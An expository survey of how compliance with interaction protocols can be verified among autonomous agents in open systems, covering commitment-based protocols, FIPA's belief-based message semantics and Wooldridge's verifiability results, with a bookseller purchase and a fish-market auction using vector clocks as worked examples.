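# Verifying that autonomous agents comply with interaction protocols in open systems

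## Open systems, interaction protocols and the question of compliance

In computer science, an agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation and chooses its own actions, including whether to do what another agent asks. Agents that interact need an interaction protocol, a shared set of rules for which messages agents in each role may send, in what order, and what those messages oblige them to do. An agent complies with a protocol when its behaviour in an interaction follows these rules. Checking compliance is fairly easy when one company writes and runs every agent, because the company can read and fix the code. It is much harder in an open system such as the internet, where independent parties build and run the agents, agents may join or leave, and no common authority can give them orders. Researchers took up the problem in the late 1990s, when they expected programs to trade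 with one another over the web, and it has returned with the protocols that now connect AI agents to tools and to each other.

### A purchase between two agents

Suppose a law firm's purchasing agent wants a certain book and a bookseller's sales agent has a copy for $12. Chopra and Singh (2006), in *Producing Compliant Interactions*, lay out a small protocol that fits the case. It has two roles, customer and merchant, and runs as follows:

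1. The customer asks the merchant for a quote.
2. The merchant offers the item at a price, or replies that it has none, which ends the conversation.
3. The customer accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection ends the conversation.
4. Either the customer pays or the merchant sends the goods.
5. Whichever party has not yet performed now does so.

Four complete conversations fit these rules: one where there is no book to sell, one where the customer declines, one where payment comes before delivery and one where payment comes after.

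Some of the messages do more than take a turn. They create commitments, a commitment being a public obligation of one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor) to bring about a stated condition. Singh and Chopra, in *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent once the antecedent holds. In their version of the purchase the messages have these effects:

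| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | merchant | creates C(merchant, customer, payment, book): if you pay, I owe you the book |
| Accept | customer | creates C(customer, merchant, book, payment): if you deliver, I owe you the money |
| Reject | customer | releases the merchant from the offer |
| Deliver | merchant | informs the customer that the book has arrived |
| Pay | customer | informs the merchant that the money has arrived |

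If the bookseller delivers first, the law firm's conditional promise becomes an unconditional debt of $12. The commitments allow the firm to pay early or late, or to have someone else pay, and it complies as long as the debt is eventually discharged.

### Autonomy and heterogeneity

In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999), Venkatraman and Singh identified two features of agents in open systems that put compliance in doubt. The agents are autonomous, meaning that there are few constraints on their behaviour, because their users are independent of one another. The law firm can therefore set its agent to pay late, or never, and the bookseller cannot prevent it. The agents are also heterogeneous, meaning that there are few constraints on their construction, because their designers are independent too. This keeps the bookseller from reassuring itself by reading the agent's code,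 since there is no standard design to compare it with and the vendor may regard the code as a trade secret.

Chopra and Singh describe an agent's design as a combination of public protocols and policies private to each agent. Paying only after the goods arrive, for example, is a legitimate policy, and people want agents partly because agents can apply such policies on their behalf. But until some deadline has passed, an outside observer cannot distinguish a policy of paying late from a policy of never paying.

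Writers use "open" in different senses. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system open if its members' internal architectures are not publicly known, its members do not necessarily share a measure of what is good for the whole, and nobody can predict their behaviour. They conclude that members may fail to follow the rules, or may choose not to, in pursuit of their own goals. Other writers mean only that agents can join and leave freely. Alberti, in *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction*, treats the two ideas as separate in principle but expects them to go together in practice, since if anyone can join a system, unknown or malicious agents can too.

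The web has long had ways to encrypt traffic and establish identities, which help the bookseller know whom it is dealing with. But Venkatraman and Singh point out that authenticating a party does not establish whether it will comply. A party with impeccable credentials can still break the rules, through error or malice, while one that refuses to identify itself may be quite willing to follow them. If the bookseller knows that the order really came from the law firm, it knows whom to chase for the $12, but not whether the firm will pay. The confusion between identity and compliance persists in current designs. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, an Internet-Draft from 2026, separates claims about a user's authority, an agent's identity, the delegation of powers and the evidence for past actions, because a protocol that combines them all in one token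 can imply more accountability than the receiver can verify.

### Form, order and promises

An agent can go wrong at three levels, and they call for different evidence.

The lowest level is the form of a message. The law firm's agent might send an acceptance that names no item, or one with the price in a field where the bookseller's software expects a date. A receiver can usually catch such errors by checking that message alone against the published format.

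The next thing to check is the order of messages. An acceptance that arrives before any offer may be correctly formed, but there is nothing for it to accept. To catch this, a checker needs the message record, which contains the messages an observer has sent, received or overheard and what is known of their order. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) describe traditional distributed computing as specifying interaction at about this level, by which messages occur and in what order. Venkatraman and Singh treat order as the first test of compliance, so an agent that departs from the sequence for its role is in violation even before its promises are checked.

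The third level is doing what the messages promised. The law firm's agent fails here if it asks, accepts and takes delivery, all in good form and in the right order, but then does not pay. This failure costs the bookseller money and is the hardest to establish. Without a deadline, non-payment never becomes a violation, so Singh and Chopra say that a creditor is sure to learn of a breach eventually only if the commitment includes one. They also assume that the creditor can observe the discharge of a commitment, for example because a message marks it. But a message record may include a report of payment and nothing about the bank account, so it may not show whether the money was paid.

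Departing from the protocol is not always a failure. Chopra and Singh imagine a customer that sends the merchant a reminder about goods it is owed, although the protocol has no reminder message. They consider this customer's design acceptable because the merchant can ignore the reminder, the sale goes through and no commitment remains unmet. They do not accept the design of a customer that keeps the goods without paying.

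A deal can also fail when every agent follows the protocol. If the law firm's agent pays only after receiving the goods and the bookseller's agent ships only after being paid, they will wait for each other forever, even though the protocol allows each policy. Compliance is therefore not sufficient for interoperation, meaning that agents manage to work together, but for the argument below it only has to be necessary.

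### Who can check, and from what evidence

Compliance concerns a single interaction, while a program or library conforms if it meets the specification in every interaction it could have. Venkatraman and Singh observe that a single bad run shows that something is wrong with how the agents were built, but a good run does not show that they were built correctly, because an agent may still misbehave in other circumstances. A bookseller with a thousand paid invoices from the law firm therefore has evidence of compliance in each of those transactions, but this does not prove conformance.

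Four parties might do the checking:

| Who checks | Evidence | Main limit in an open system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's designer | the program itself | outsiders must take the designer's word |
| A certifier | responses to test messages, sometimes the program | tests cover only some situations |
| The counterparty | messages it has sent and received | it misses what passes between others |
| A third party | messages it overhears or that participants hand over | it needs access, and records it can trust |

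What each can establish depends on the information it holds. Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, built a framework on this point, distinguishing agents' internals, their observable behaviour and the normative specifications, which are the rules agents are supposed to follow. Chesani (2007), in *Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols*, summarises their classification as three types of verification:

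- **Type 1: verify that an agent will always comply.** The checker works at design time from a representation of the agent, using a proof technique such as model checking, in which a computer searches through the states a system can reach. This needs access to the agent's internals.
- **Type 2: verify compliance by observation.** The checker compares observed behaviour with the specification, either while the agents interact or afterwards from logs. It needs no knowledge of the internals.
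- **Type 3: verify protocol properties.** The checker works from the protocol alone and proves that some property holds in every interaction that follows the rules.

Alberti sets aside the design-time proof about agents for open systems because the agents' internals are generally inaccessible. That seems right for the bookseller, but less so for the law firm, which can examine its own agent or pay someone to do it. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) asked how to tell whether a program that claims to conform to a communication standard really does, and designed a language for which this could realistically be verified.

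A certifier who sends test messages and grades the replies does not fit neatly into the scheme. The certifier observes the agent's behavior, but customers want to treat the certificate as a claim about the agent's design, and a finite set of test conversations cannot fully support such a claim.

Proofs about the protocol can show whether the bookseller could detect a breach by the law firm. This is nearly as useful as knowing whether the firm will comply, which the proofs cannot show. Singh and Chopra call a protocol transparent if each role in it can verify the compliance of its debtors. The simple two-party sale is transparent if the promises have deadlines and the creditor can see when they are met. If the bookseller hands delivery over to a courier whose messages go only to the bookseller, the law firm may no longer see everything that bears on what it is owed, however closely it watches.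 The protocol's designer can find such gaps before any agent runs.

### The argument that unverifiable protocols are useless

If nobody has a dependable way to check whether agents comply, Venkatraman and Singh wrote, then "the very idea of protocols for interoperation is subverted". Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents in an open system have independent designers and users, so they can work together only by way of a shared protocol.
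2. A protocol makes this possible by letting each agent rely on what the others will do. Publishing it is not enough, because the others must also follow it.
3. Autonomous agents may fail to follow it, through error, malice or private policy.
4. An agent can therefore rely on the protocol only if someone is able to determine whether the others comply.
5. Because the agents are heterogeneous and their internals are private, the only evidence for this is observable behaviour.
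6. So a protocol whose requirements nobody can check against observable behaviour gives agents nothing to rely on, and as a standard for interoperation it is useless.

The main agent languages of the 1990s rested on mentalist semantics, which defines what a message means by the beliefs and intentions of the agents that exchange it. If a rule permits an agent to assert only what it believes, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender has followed the rule. Venkatraman and Singh proposed instead defining messages by the commitments they create, which an observer can test against a message record. Their test assumes, for simplicity, that agents are not malicious and do not forge the timestamps on their messages, even though malice is one of the reasons they give for needing verification.

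Most of the weight falls on step 4, and there are several ways to resist it.

One response is to deny that strangers need proof. A bookseller that loses the occasional $12 may prefer to write it off, and plenty of ordinary commerce works this way. The premise that strangers need proof seems more plausible when more is at stake. In *Guaranteeing Properties for E-commerce Systems*, Guerin and Pitt (2002) consider agents that spend money and make legally binding contracts, and suggest that owners may be reluctant to delegate such tasks without assurances about the system. The premise could therefore hold for some transactions but not others, in which case "useless" would be too strong a word for most protocols.

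Another is to say that incentives can replace verification. Guerin and Pitt themselves use game theory to design public rules under which an agent cannot profit from lying to its peers. Where such rules are available and agents pursue their own profit, nobody has to detect lies. Reputation and penalties, however, still depend on detection. Venkatraman and Singh suggest that a wronged agent could report the culprit to an authority or warn other agents, but someone must first detect the violation. Parties may also comply for reasons that no designer arranged, as many crawlers have done with robots.txt, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may fetch.

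The last is tolerance of errors. Software that ignores what it does not recognise can often carry on with a partner that deviates slightly from the protocol, as the merchant does with the unexpected reminder. If most deviations are like that, agents might interoperate well enough without any checking. But Chopra and Singh also describe a customer that asks for warranty information, which their protocol does not provide for, and withholds payment until it gets an answer. The merchant ignores this request too, so it never receives payment.

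## KQML and FIPA: message standards defined by agents' beliefs

Of the languages Venkatraman and Singh had in mind, the first that many projects shared was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. It grew out of a knowledge-sharing programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and *History, State of the Art and Challenges* dates its origin to the early 1990s. A KQML message contains a sender, a receiver, some content and a message type such as "tell". Its designers pictured every agent as holding a virtual knowledge base, so telling another agent a fact meant reporting on one's own knowledge base, and asking meant trying to get information from the other agent's. They defined these meanings informally, and different projects interpreted them differently. By the late 1990s, KQML had split into dialects.

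France Télécom developed Arcol in the early 1990s for programs that converse with a human user. Arcol has fewer message types than KQML and defines each of them in formal logic, by what the agents believe and intend. It also requires agents to tell the truth and help each other, which is reasonable when one company writes the program and the only other party is the customer it serves. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association registered in Geneva, then used Arcol's logic as the basis for a public standard for systems with no single owner, hoping that exact definitions would prevent another round of dialects. The first draft of the standard came out in early 1997, and by June 2002 FIPA had 56 member companies and universities (FIPA, 2002).

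### The definition of "inform"

The standard that FIPA adopted in December 2002 contains 22 message types, which it calls communicative acts. "Inform" matters most, because FIPA builds several of the others out of it, including the messages for proposing, agreeing and accepting. When agent i informs agent j of a proposition φ, the definition is:

- Feasibility preconditions: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
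- Rational effect: Bⱼφ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | the sender and the receiver |
| φ | the content, a statement that is true or false |
| Bᵢφ | i believes φ |
| Uᵢφ | i is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely true than false |
| Bifⱼφ | j believes φ, or believes that φ is false |
| Uifⱼφ | j is uncertain, in the sense above, about φ or about its negation |
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | not, and, or |

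The preconditions require the sender to believe φ and not to believe that the receiver already has a firm or tentative view on it. The sender does not have to find out what the receiver thinks. The rational effect, which is the reason for sending the message, is that the receiver comes to believe φ. This effect is not guaranteed, since the receiver may not trust the sender, but the definition entitles the receiver to conclude that the sender believes φ.

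FIPA models belief with a standard logic called KD45, in which an agent never holds contradictory beliefs, is never mistaken about what it believes, and believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. No real program fits that description completely, because it could never finish drawing all the consequences of a large set of facts.

When the law firm's agent accepts the bookseller's offer of the $12 book, FIPA treats the acceptance as an "inform" whose content is that the firm intends the bookseller to deliver the book once any conditions hold. The acceptance is therefore a report on the firm's state of mind. The report may well be honest, but nothing in the definition obliges the firm to pay.

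### Avi, Bob and the rain

In 1998, Singh asked how one could catch an agent breaking such a rule. In his example, an agent named Avi informs another, Bob, that it is raining. Bob can't tell whether Avi has complied without knowing whether Avi believes that it is raining, and he has only the message to go on.

Access to Avi's source code might not settle whether Avi believes it is raining. A rule could require the word "raining" to appear in a data structure labelled "beliefs", but most practical programs have no such structure, so they could not use the language. Two agents might also have identical lists of beliefs but run such different programs over them that it would be strange to say they believed the same things. Without the rule, a designer can claim whatever is convenient about the agent's beliefs. Singh objected that compliance then depends on the documentation, and a designer could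 establish it by adding a comment to the code saying that the program is correct.

Singh argued more generally, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, that under the theories of mental concepts then current, even someone who knew every detail of an agent's construction could not uniquely determine its beliefs and intentions. This claim is stronger than saying that an agent's internals are private, because it would imply that access to the code does not help.

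Singh points out, however, that a listener may detect insincerity when a speaker makes contradictory statements at about the same time. If Avi tells Bob that it is raining and in the same second tells a third agent that it is dry, under KD45 Avi cannot believe both, so at least one message broke the rule. Somebody would need to see both messages, and Avi could say that it had changed its mind in between. An observer can therefore sometimes show that an agent was insincere, but can never show from the messages that it was sincere.

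Singh's other example concerns the condition about the receiver. Avi and Bob have haggled and settled on $5, and Avi wants to repeat the price to close the deal. Let φ be the statement that the price is $5. Avi believes φ, so it would be sincere. But Avi also believes that Bob believes φ, because the two have just agreed on it. Avi therefore believes Bifⱼφ, which the precondition forbids. Avi cannot use FIPA's two other basic assertions either, because it could "confirm" the price only if it believed that Bob was uncertain about it, and "disconfirm" it only if it believed that the price was not $5. The condition about the receiver also forbids a sender to repeat an "inform" if it thinks that the first copy arrived and convinced the receiver.

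People often close a deal by repeating its terms to put the agreement on record. The definition of "inform" doesn't cover this use because it treats an assertion as a way of changing what the listener believes. Singh contrasts this definition with an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the bidder meant it, and with a web shop, where pressing the submit button authorises a charge to the card. He wanted messages to be defined in the same way, by the commitments they create.

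### Wooldridge's verification problem

Wooldridge restates the complaint as a problem about programs. Given a program πᵢ and a communication language L_C whose semantics, written …_C, attaches a condition to each message, the problem is to determine whether πᵢ respects …_C whenever it communicates in L_C. For "inform", a checker would have to show that the sender's belief condition is true at every point where the program can send the message. Wooldridge regards the corresponding syntax check as trivial.

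Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, put the question in a formal framework. The framework consists of a program and a set of local states for each agent, the communication language, a second language for writing conditions on messages, and the interpretations that connect them. Such a framework is verifiable if a procedure can decide, from the text of a program, whether the program meets the conditions on the messages it sends.

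FIPA's definitions fail this test mainly because nothing connects them to programs. In a logic such as KD45, an agent believes φ if φ is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. To apply this to a program, a checker needs a rule for deriving the set of compatible worlds from the contents of the program's memory. FIPA gives no such rule. As Wooldridge put it, nobody understood how to attribute mental states of this kind to programs. The obstacle to checking whether πᵢ believes φ is therefore that the standard does not define what would make it true, rather than that the answer is hard to compute.

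Even if the missing rule were supplied, no general procedure could check every program for compliance. FIPA's logic includes first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a first-order formula is valid. A checker might still succeed with many programs.

An annex to FIPA's 2002 standard says that agents claiming to conform must behave in accordance with the definitions. In the next paragraph, FIPA acknowledges that it has not solved the problem of conformance testing, which is how to demonstrate unambiguously that a given agent is correct with respect to the formal model, and leaves it to further work. Wooldridge had described this problem in print four years earlier.

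### Languages that a checker can handle

Wooldridge kept the style of definition but tied the mental terms to something in the program. His 1998 paper gives two example languages. One uses classical propositional logic, in which statements are true or false and combine through "and", "or" and "not". The other adds an operator for what an agent knows, defined by the program's states.

Verification in these languages is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but showing that none exists may require searching a vast number of cases. Thirty true-or-false variables already have about a billion combinations. Unless P equals NP, no method can be efficient on every instance, though solvers often handle large problems of this kind in practice. This is a great improvement on FIPA's logic, since there is at least a procedure that always ends with an answer.

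Wooldridge's 1999 language is richer, with four message types: inform, ask-whether, commit (to do something before a condition becomes true) and refrain (from doing something until a condition becomes true). An agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ, which means that φ is true whenever the agent's local state is exactly as it is now. The local state consists of the point the agent's program has reached in its code and the values in its memory.

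Wooldridge illustrates this with an eight-line program. It sets a variable x to 5, promises not to tell the other agent that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7, adds 1 to x repeatedly, and announces that x is greater than 6 as soon as this is true. The program complies because it makes the announcement when x has reached 7, as promised, and it knows the value of x, which is one of its own variables. In general, one writes a logical theory describing everything the program can do, then proves that the rules for each message follow from it. The logic is again an extension of first-order logic, so the method can be used to construct proofs about particular programs, but a machine is not guaranteed always to find one.

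Requiring knowledge instead of belief makes the rule stricter, because whatever an agent knows in this sense is true, whereas a belief may be false. Suppose Avi has a rain sensor that sometimes reads "wet" in dry weather. Under FIPA's definition, Avi can believe the sensor and sincerely tell Bob that it is raining. Under Wooldridge's definition it cannot, because the same local state also occurs when there is no rain. Avi could properly report only that its sensor reads "wet". Most agents in an open system will make honest mistakes about the outside world, and so will break the rule. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, not a proposed standard, so this is perhaps not a criticism of him, but it does suggest that making the language checkable made it less useful.

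It is also synchronous, so a sender stops work until the recipient executes a matching "receive" action. This would be risky between strangers, because a bookseller could stall a customer's agent by never executing that action.

Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, instead built the beliefs into the agents. They designed a programming language, MABLE, in which every agent has explicit lists of its beliefs, desires and intentions. The program checks whether an agent believes that a variable equals 10 by looking for that fact in the agent's list of beliefs. Developers define the message types in a separate file, with a condition for sending each type and a result of receiving it, so they can try different definitions on the same agents. A compiler then translates the whole system into the input format of SPIN, an existing model checker. Wooldridge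 and colleagues believed they were the first to use model checking to verify whether agents conform to a communication language.

MABLE avoids Singh's objection by defining an agent's beliefs as whatever the list contains. If a developer makes belief in the content a condition for sending "inform", an agent that lacks the belief waits instead of sending an insincere message. But everyone has to write their agents in MABLE, which restricts the freedom of design that an open system is supposed to allow. The model checker also needs a closed system with a finite number of states, so Wooldridge and colleagues do not let agents take input from outside while they run. A developer has to model the environment as another agent. For the bookseller, this would mean modelling all its possible customers, and the proof would hold only for customers who behave like the model.

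All of these methods start from the program, so a bookseller who sees only the messages is no better off than before.

### The case for belief-based definitions

FIPA's definitions can be read as guidance for designers, in which case the lack of a test matters much less. This reading has some support in the standard, which says that its model of communication is not a proposed architecture for agents, and that an agent's goals and intentions might exist only implicitly, in the programming assumptions of a simple Java program. On this reading, a programmer uses the condition "the sender believes φ" to decide when it is appropriate for an agent to send the message.

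*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) describes the trade-off. Defining messages by mental states is neutral about how agents work inside, but it makes conformance impossible to determine in general. Wooldridge treats FIPA's vagueness about what a belief is in a program as the defect, but this vagueness also allows a rule-based planner and a small database program to use the same language. Wooldridge is one of the paper's four authors, so he evidently accepted that the approach had an advantage.

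The definitions also let agents plan what to say. Each message type has an intended effect, so an agent that wants Bob to believe that it is raining can search for messages with that effect and check which of them it is in a position to send. It would choose "inform" if it thinks Bob has no view, and "disconfirm" if it thinks he holds the opposite view. Programmers therefore don't need to script every conversation for such an agent in advance. Researchers also used belief-based definitions to prove properties of whole protocols, for example that the contract net, in which a manager invites bids for a task and awards it to a bidder, always ends.

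This seems a good defence of beliefs as a design tool, and Singh was happy for developers to use them when building their own agents. It is a weaker defence of FIPA's standard, which calls the definitions normative and entitles the receiver of an "inform" to conclude that the sender believes it. That conclusion is justified only if senders generally follow the rule, and guidance that strangers are free to ignore gives the receiver no reason to think they do. FIPA recognised that an agent might have reason to be insincere, such as to protect confidential information, but a footnote puts such cases beyond the scope of the specification. These cases are common in negotiation, where a customer who would pay $15 for the book has good reason not to say so.

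### What FIPA's platforms achieved, and why they did not spread

In the early 2000s Agentcities, a family of projects involving more than 100 organisations in 20 countries, deployed a network of agent platforms based on FIPA's standards. A platform is the software that hosts agents, carries their messages and helps them find each other. The network showed that independent organisations could set up platforms to a common standard, which KQML's dialects had not allowed. Its size does not show how much useful business agents with different owners did over it, or whether any of them believed what they asserted.

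Formal definitions of belief probably contributed little to what the agents achieved. JADE is a Java toolkit for building agents to FIPA's standards. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* explains that the toolkit did not explicitly take the semantic side of FIPA's language into account, and offers an extension that does. Among other things, the extension checks that the content of an "inform" is a proposition and not an action. This test is useful, and a program can apply it to a single message without knowing anything about the sender's mental state. An agent built on plain JADE could send an "inform" without the toolkit checking whether the agent believed the content.

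FIPA's language never became the usual way for companies' programs to interact. Wooldridge had predicted in 1999 that software engineers were unlikely to accept an agent language without a practical conformance test, and FIPA's had no such test. The lack of a test may explain why the language didn't become standard, but his prediction doesn't prove that it does.

Because developers cannot test their agents against the official definitions, they may ignore them and rely on their own understanding of each message. These understandings would then drift apart, and the standard would fragment as KQML did. This account is partly plausible. KQML fragmented because its definitions were too loose, and a precise definition that nobody can enforce leaves developers almost as free as a loose one. JADE's neglect of the semantics also fits the account.

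But JADE is also evidence against this explanation. It leaves out the belief conditions, which in effect reduces FIPA's language to message formats and permitted sequences that are easy to check. If the unverifiable part had been the main obstacle, this reduced version should have done well outside research projects, but it did not. The test is imperfect because JADE removed the unverifiable meanings without replacing them with checkable ones, but it does suggest that something else was holding the standard back.

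FIPA's 2002 standard requires a compliant agent to implement only one of the 22 message types, "not-understood". Two compliant agents could therefore have no other message type in common. Even agents that share "inform" need a language for its content and an agreed vocabulary, and FIPA leaves the choice of both to the parties. If the bookseller's agent uses "price" and the law firm's agent is programmed for "cost", they cannot complete a sale, even if each can verify that the other is sincere.

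Another explanation is that agents depended on platforms. A company that wanted to join had to run or connect to an agent platform with its own management services, while a company that wanted to publish on the web needed only a web server. The web also spread even though nobody can check from a web page whether its author believes it. But the web's protocols do not require authors to believe what they publish. They specify requests and responses that the software at either end can check. The web's spread is therefore evidence against the idea that strangers will not communicate without a test of sincerity, but it is consistent with the narrower idea that a standard should not contain rules that nobody can test.

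Demand may also have been low. Few companies in 2002 had autonomous programs that needed to negotiate with strangers' programs, and those that wanted to exchange orders could agree on a format with their trading partners. It is hard to say how much each problem contributed. Platform dependence, missing vocabularies and low demand probably contributed most. The main effect of unverifiability was probably that the formal semantics, which FIPA had introduced to address KQML's dialects, made no practical difference.

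### Reading beliefs from a language model

Singh and Wooldridge both tied their arguments to what people understood at the time. Singh referred to then-current theories of mental concepts, and Wooldridge wrote that nobody then understood how to attribute mental states to programs. Many agents now run on large language models, and interpretability researchers have been trying to work out what those models represent internally. If they can determine whether a model believes what it asserts, FIPA's sincerity condition might become testable.

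They have made some progress with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the statement it is processing is true. Probes often do much better than chance, but one that works on some kinds of statement can fail on others. This weakens the objection that a checker can learn nothing from a model's internals. A developer who finds that a model's internal activity contradicts its message has evidence of insincerity that neither Bob nor a reader of Avi's source code would have had.

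It is still some way from the test that FIPA's definition requires. A checker would need to decide which internal pattern counts as a belief, and that choice might be as open to dispute as Singh's data structure labelled "beliefs". The pattern would also not satisfy KD45, because language models can contradict themselves and miss the consequences of what they represent. The agent is also not the same thing as the model. The law firm's agent may keep its orders in a database, so that part of what it "believes" about the book lies outside the network. To check the whole definition of "inform", the tool would also have to read the agent's beliefs about the receiver's beliefs.

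Even if all of this could be solved, the bookseller would normally have no access to the internals of the law firm's agent. The firm would have good reasons not to grant it, since the same access might reveal the highest price it was willing to pay. Public model weights would not be enough, because the bookseller would also need the agent's instructions and the other material it was working from, as well as some assurance that this model had sent the message. In practice the bookseller would have to trust a statement from the firm or its model supplier that a probe had found nothing wrong. That statement might be worth having, but it would cover only what the agent believed and intended when it sent the message, and a firm that sincerely intends to pay $12 can still fail to pay it.

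## The fish market: testing commitments against the message record

Venkatraman and Singh base their test of compliance on what agents can observe. A seller, for example, can see whether a buyer's money arrives but not whether the buyer means to pay. Their method lets any agent check promises against the messages it has sent and received, and they apply it to an auction modelled on traditional fish markets.

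An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish. Each bidder answers Yes or No, and silence counts as No. If exactly one bidder says Yes, that bidder gets the fish. If nobody does, the auctioneer lowers the price and announces again, and if several do, it raises the price. Strictly, the protocol lets the auctioneer move the price in either direction after a failed round, or leave the market. The auctioneer may even raise a price that nobody will pay, because Venkatraman and Singh deliberately leave rationality out of the rules. This omission keeps the rules short and lets agents take part even if their designers cannot show that they are rational.

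### The promises behind "advertise" and "Yes"

When the auctioneer advertises a price, it promises to sell at that price if exactly one bidder says "Yes". A bidder that says "Yes" promises to pay the price if it gets the fish. "No" creates no commitment and only helps the auctioneer count the bids.

Venkatraman and Singh write a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), where x is the debtor, y is the creditor, G is the context, and p is the condition that x has promised to bring about. The context is the organisation or system in which the commitment arises, which for the auction is the fish market. In the bookseller's protocol the third slot held the "if" part of a promise, but here any "if" goes inside p. In an example from Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a seller on eBay owes a buyer some goods. eBay is the context, and it might penalise the seller for not shipping them.

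A commitment exists regardless of what the debtor intends. Singh illustrates this with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline owes each passenger a seat, although it cannot have the goal of boarding them all.

To state the promises exactly, Venkatraman and Singh use a temporal logic, which is a logic for statements whose truth can change over time. Theirs is an adaptation of Computation Tree Logic (CTL), which represents the future as a tree in which each path is one way that events could unfold. The auction needs two of its operators. AG p means that p holds at every moment on every path, and AF p means that on every path p holds sooner or later. With A for the auctioneer, B1 and B2 for the bidders and FM for the fish market, Venkatraman and Singh define a Yes from B1 at a price of 40 as:

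create(B1, C(B1, A, FM, AG[fish → create(B1, C(B1, A, FM, AF money₄₀))]))

So by saying Yes, B1 makes a commitment to the auctioneer. The condition of this commitment is that whenever B1 has received the fish, it takes on a second commitment, to pay 40 sooner or later. The auctioneer's advertisement to B1 has the same structure:

create(A, C(A, B1, FM, AG[Yes₄₀(B1) ∧ ¬Yes₄₀(B2) → create(A, C(A, B1, FM, AF fish))]))

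If B1 says Yes and B2 does not, the auctioneer takes on a commitment to deliver. B1's bid creates this second commitment without a separate message.

A commitment whose condition mentions another commitment is a metacommitment. In this approach, a protocol is a set of metacommitments and a list of which message performs which operation. Some metacommitments are not tied to a particular message. For example, the market frees the auctioneer from its offer if two bidders say Yes at the same price, and it frees the buyer from paying if the fish turns out to be spoiled.

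### Six operations on commitments

Agents can change commitments in six ways:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | debtor | the commitment begins | one, to the creditor |
| Discharge | debtor | the debtor fulfils the commitment | one, to the creditor |
| Cancel | debtor | the debtor withdraws the commitment | one |
| Release | creditor or context | the debtor no longer owes anything | one |
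| Delegate | debtor or context | a new debtor takes over | two, to the new debtor and the creditor |
| Assign | creditor or context | a new creditor takes over | two, to the new creditor and the debtor, and sometimes a third |

The extra messages for delegating and assigning ensure that the creditor always knows who owes it what. Suppose the auctioneer assigns B1's debt to a wholesaler while B1's payment is already on its way to the auctioneer. The auctioneer must then forward the payment to the wholesaler in the third message.

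Researchers have disagreed about whether "create" requires the creditor to accept the commitment. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into the study of agents, thought it should, because he worried that an agent could otherwise use commitments to make threats. Singh replies that a merchant's offer is valid while the customer is still silently considering it. The fish market fits Singh's view, since an advertised price binds the auctioneer before anyone has answered.

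Cancelling and releasing both end a commitment without fulfilling it, but they reflect differently on the debtor. B1 cancels if it backs out of its bid. If the auctioneer instead releases B1 because the fish is bad, B1 has done nothing wrong. Singh holds that a debtor can cancel whenever it likes, and that the context, such as a marketplace, then decides whether to punish it. A marketplace might excuse a merchant who cancels because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but expel one who cancels because the price has gone up.

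### Vector clocks

To apply these definitions, an observer has to know the order of events. A delivery of fish, for example, creates a debt only if a Yes preceded it. But the agents' clocks may disagree, and messages can cross in transit. Routing every message through a central server would put them all in a single order, but Venkatraman and Singh reject this because it would impose a central authority and lose many of the advantages of a distributed system.

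They use vector clocks instead. Each agent keeps a list with one number per agent, which is its latest count of that agent's events. An agent adds one to its own number whenever it sends or receives a message, and it attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also compares the attached list with its own and keeps the higher number for each of the other agents.

In the example run, both bidders refuse a price of 50 and B1 accepts 40. The lists give the counts for the auctioneer, B1 and B2 in that order, and all three agents start at [0,0,0].

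| Message | From and to | Content | Timestamp | Receiver's clock on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | A to B1 | 50 | [1,0,0] | [1,1,0] |
| m2 | A to B2 | 50 | [2,0,0] | [2,0,1] |
| m3 | B1 to A | No | [1,2,0] | [3,2,0] |
| m4 | B2 to A | No | [2,0,2] | [4,2,2] |
| m5 | A to B1 | 40 | [5,2,2] | [5,3,2] |
| m6 | A to B2 | 40 | [6,2,2] | [6,2,3] |
| m7 | B1 to A | Yes | [5,4,2] | [7,4,2] |

When B1's first No reaches the auctioneer, for example, the auctioneer's clock is [2,0,0] and the message carries [1,2,0]. The auctioneer takes the higher number in each place, which gives [2,2,0], then adds one to the first number for the receipt, making it [3,2,0].

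The auctioneer then sends the fish and B1 sends the money. Venkatraman and Singh model both steps as messages but give no timestamps for them. By the same rules, the fish message would have the timestamp [8,4,2] and the money message [8,6,2].

One message comes before another if no number in its timestamp is higher and at least one is lower. So m1 comes before m3. The two refusals, [1,2,0] and [2,0,2], have no order because each is higher than the other in at least one position, so neither bidder could have known about the other's answer when it sent its own. When two messages have an order, the first may have influenced the second, but the timestamps cannot prove that it did.

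Each agent builds its own model of the auction from the messages it has sent or received. B1's record is fully ordered: m1, m3, m5, m7, then the fish and the money. The auctioneer's record contains every message but is only partly ordered. B1's first No could have come before the announcement of 50 to B2, after B2's No, or in between. The announcement of 40 to B2 could have come before or after B1's Yes. The first seven messages could therefore have occurred in any of six orders.

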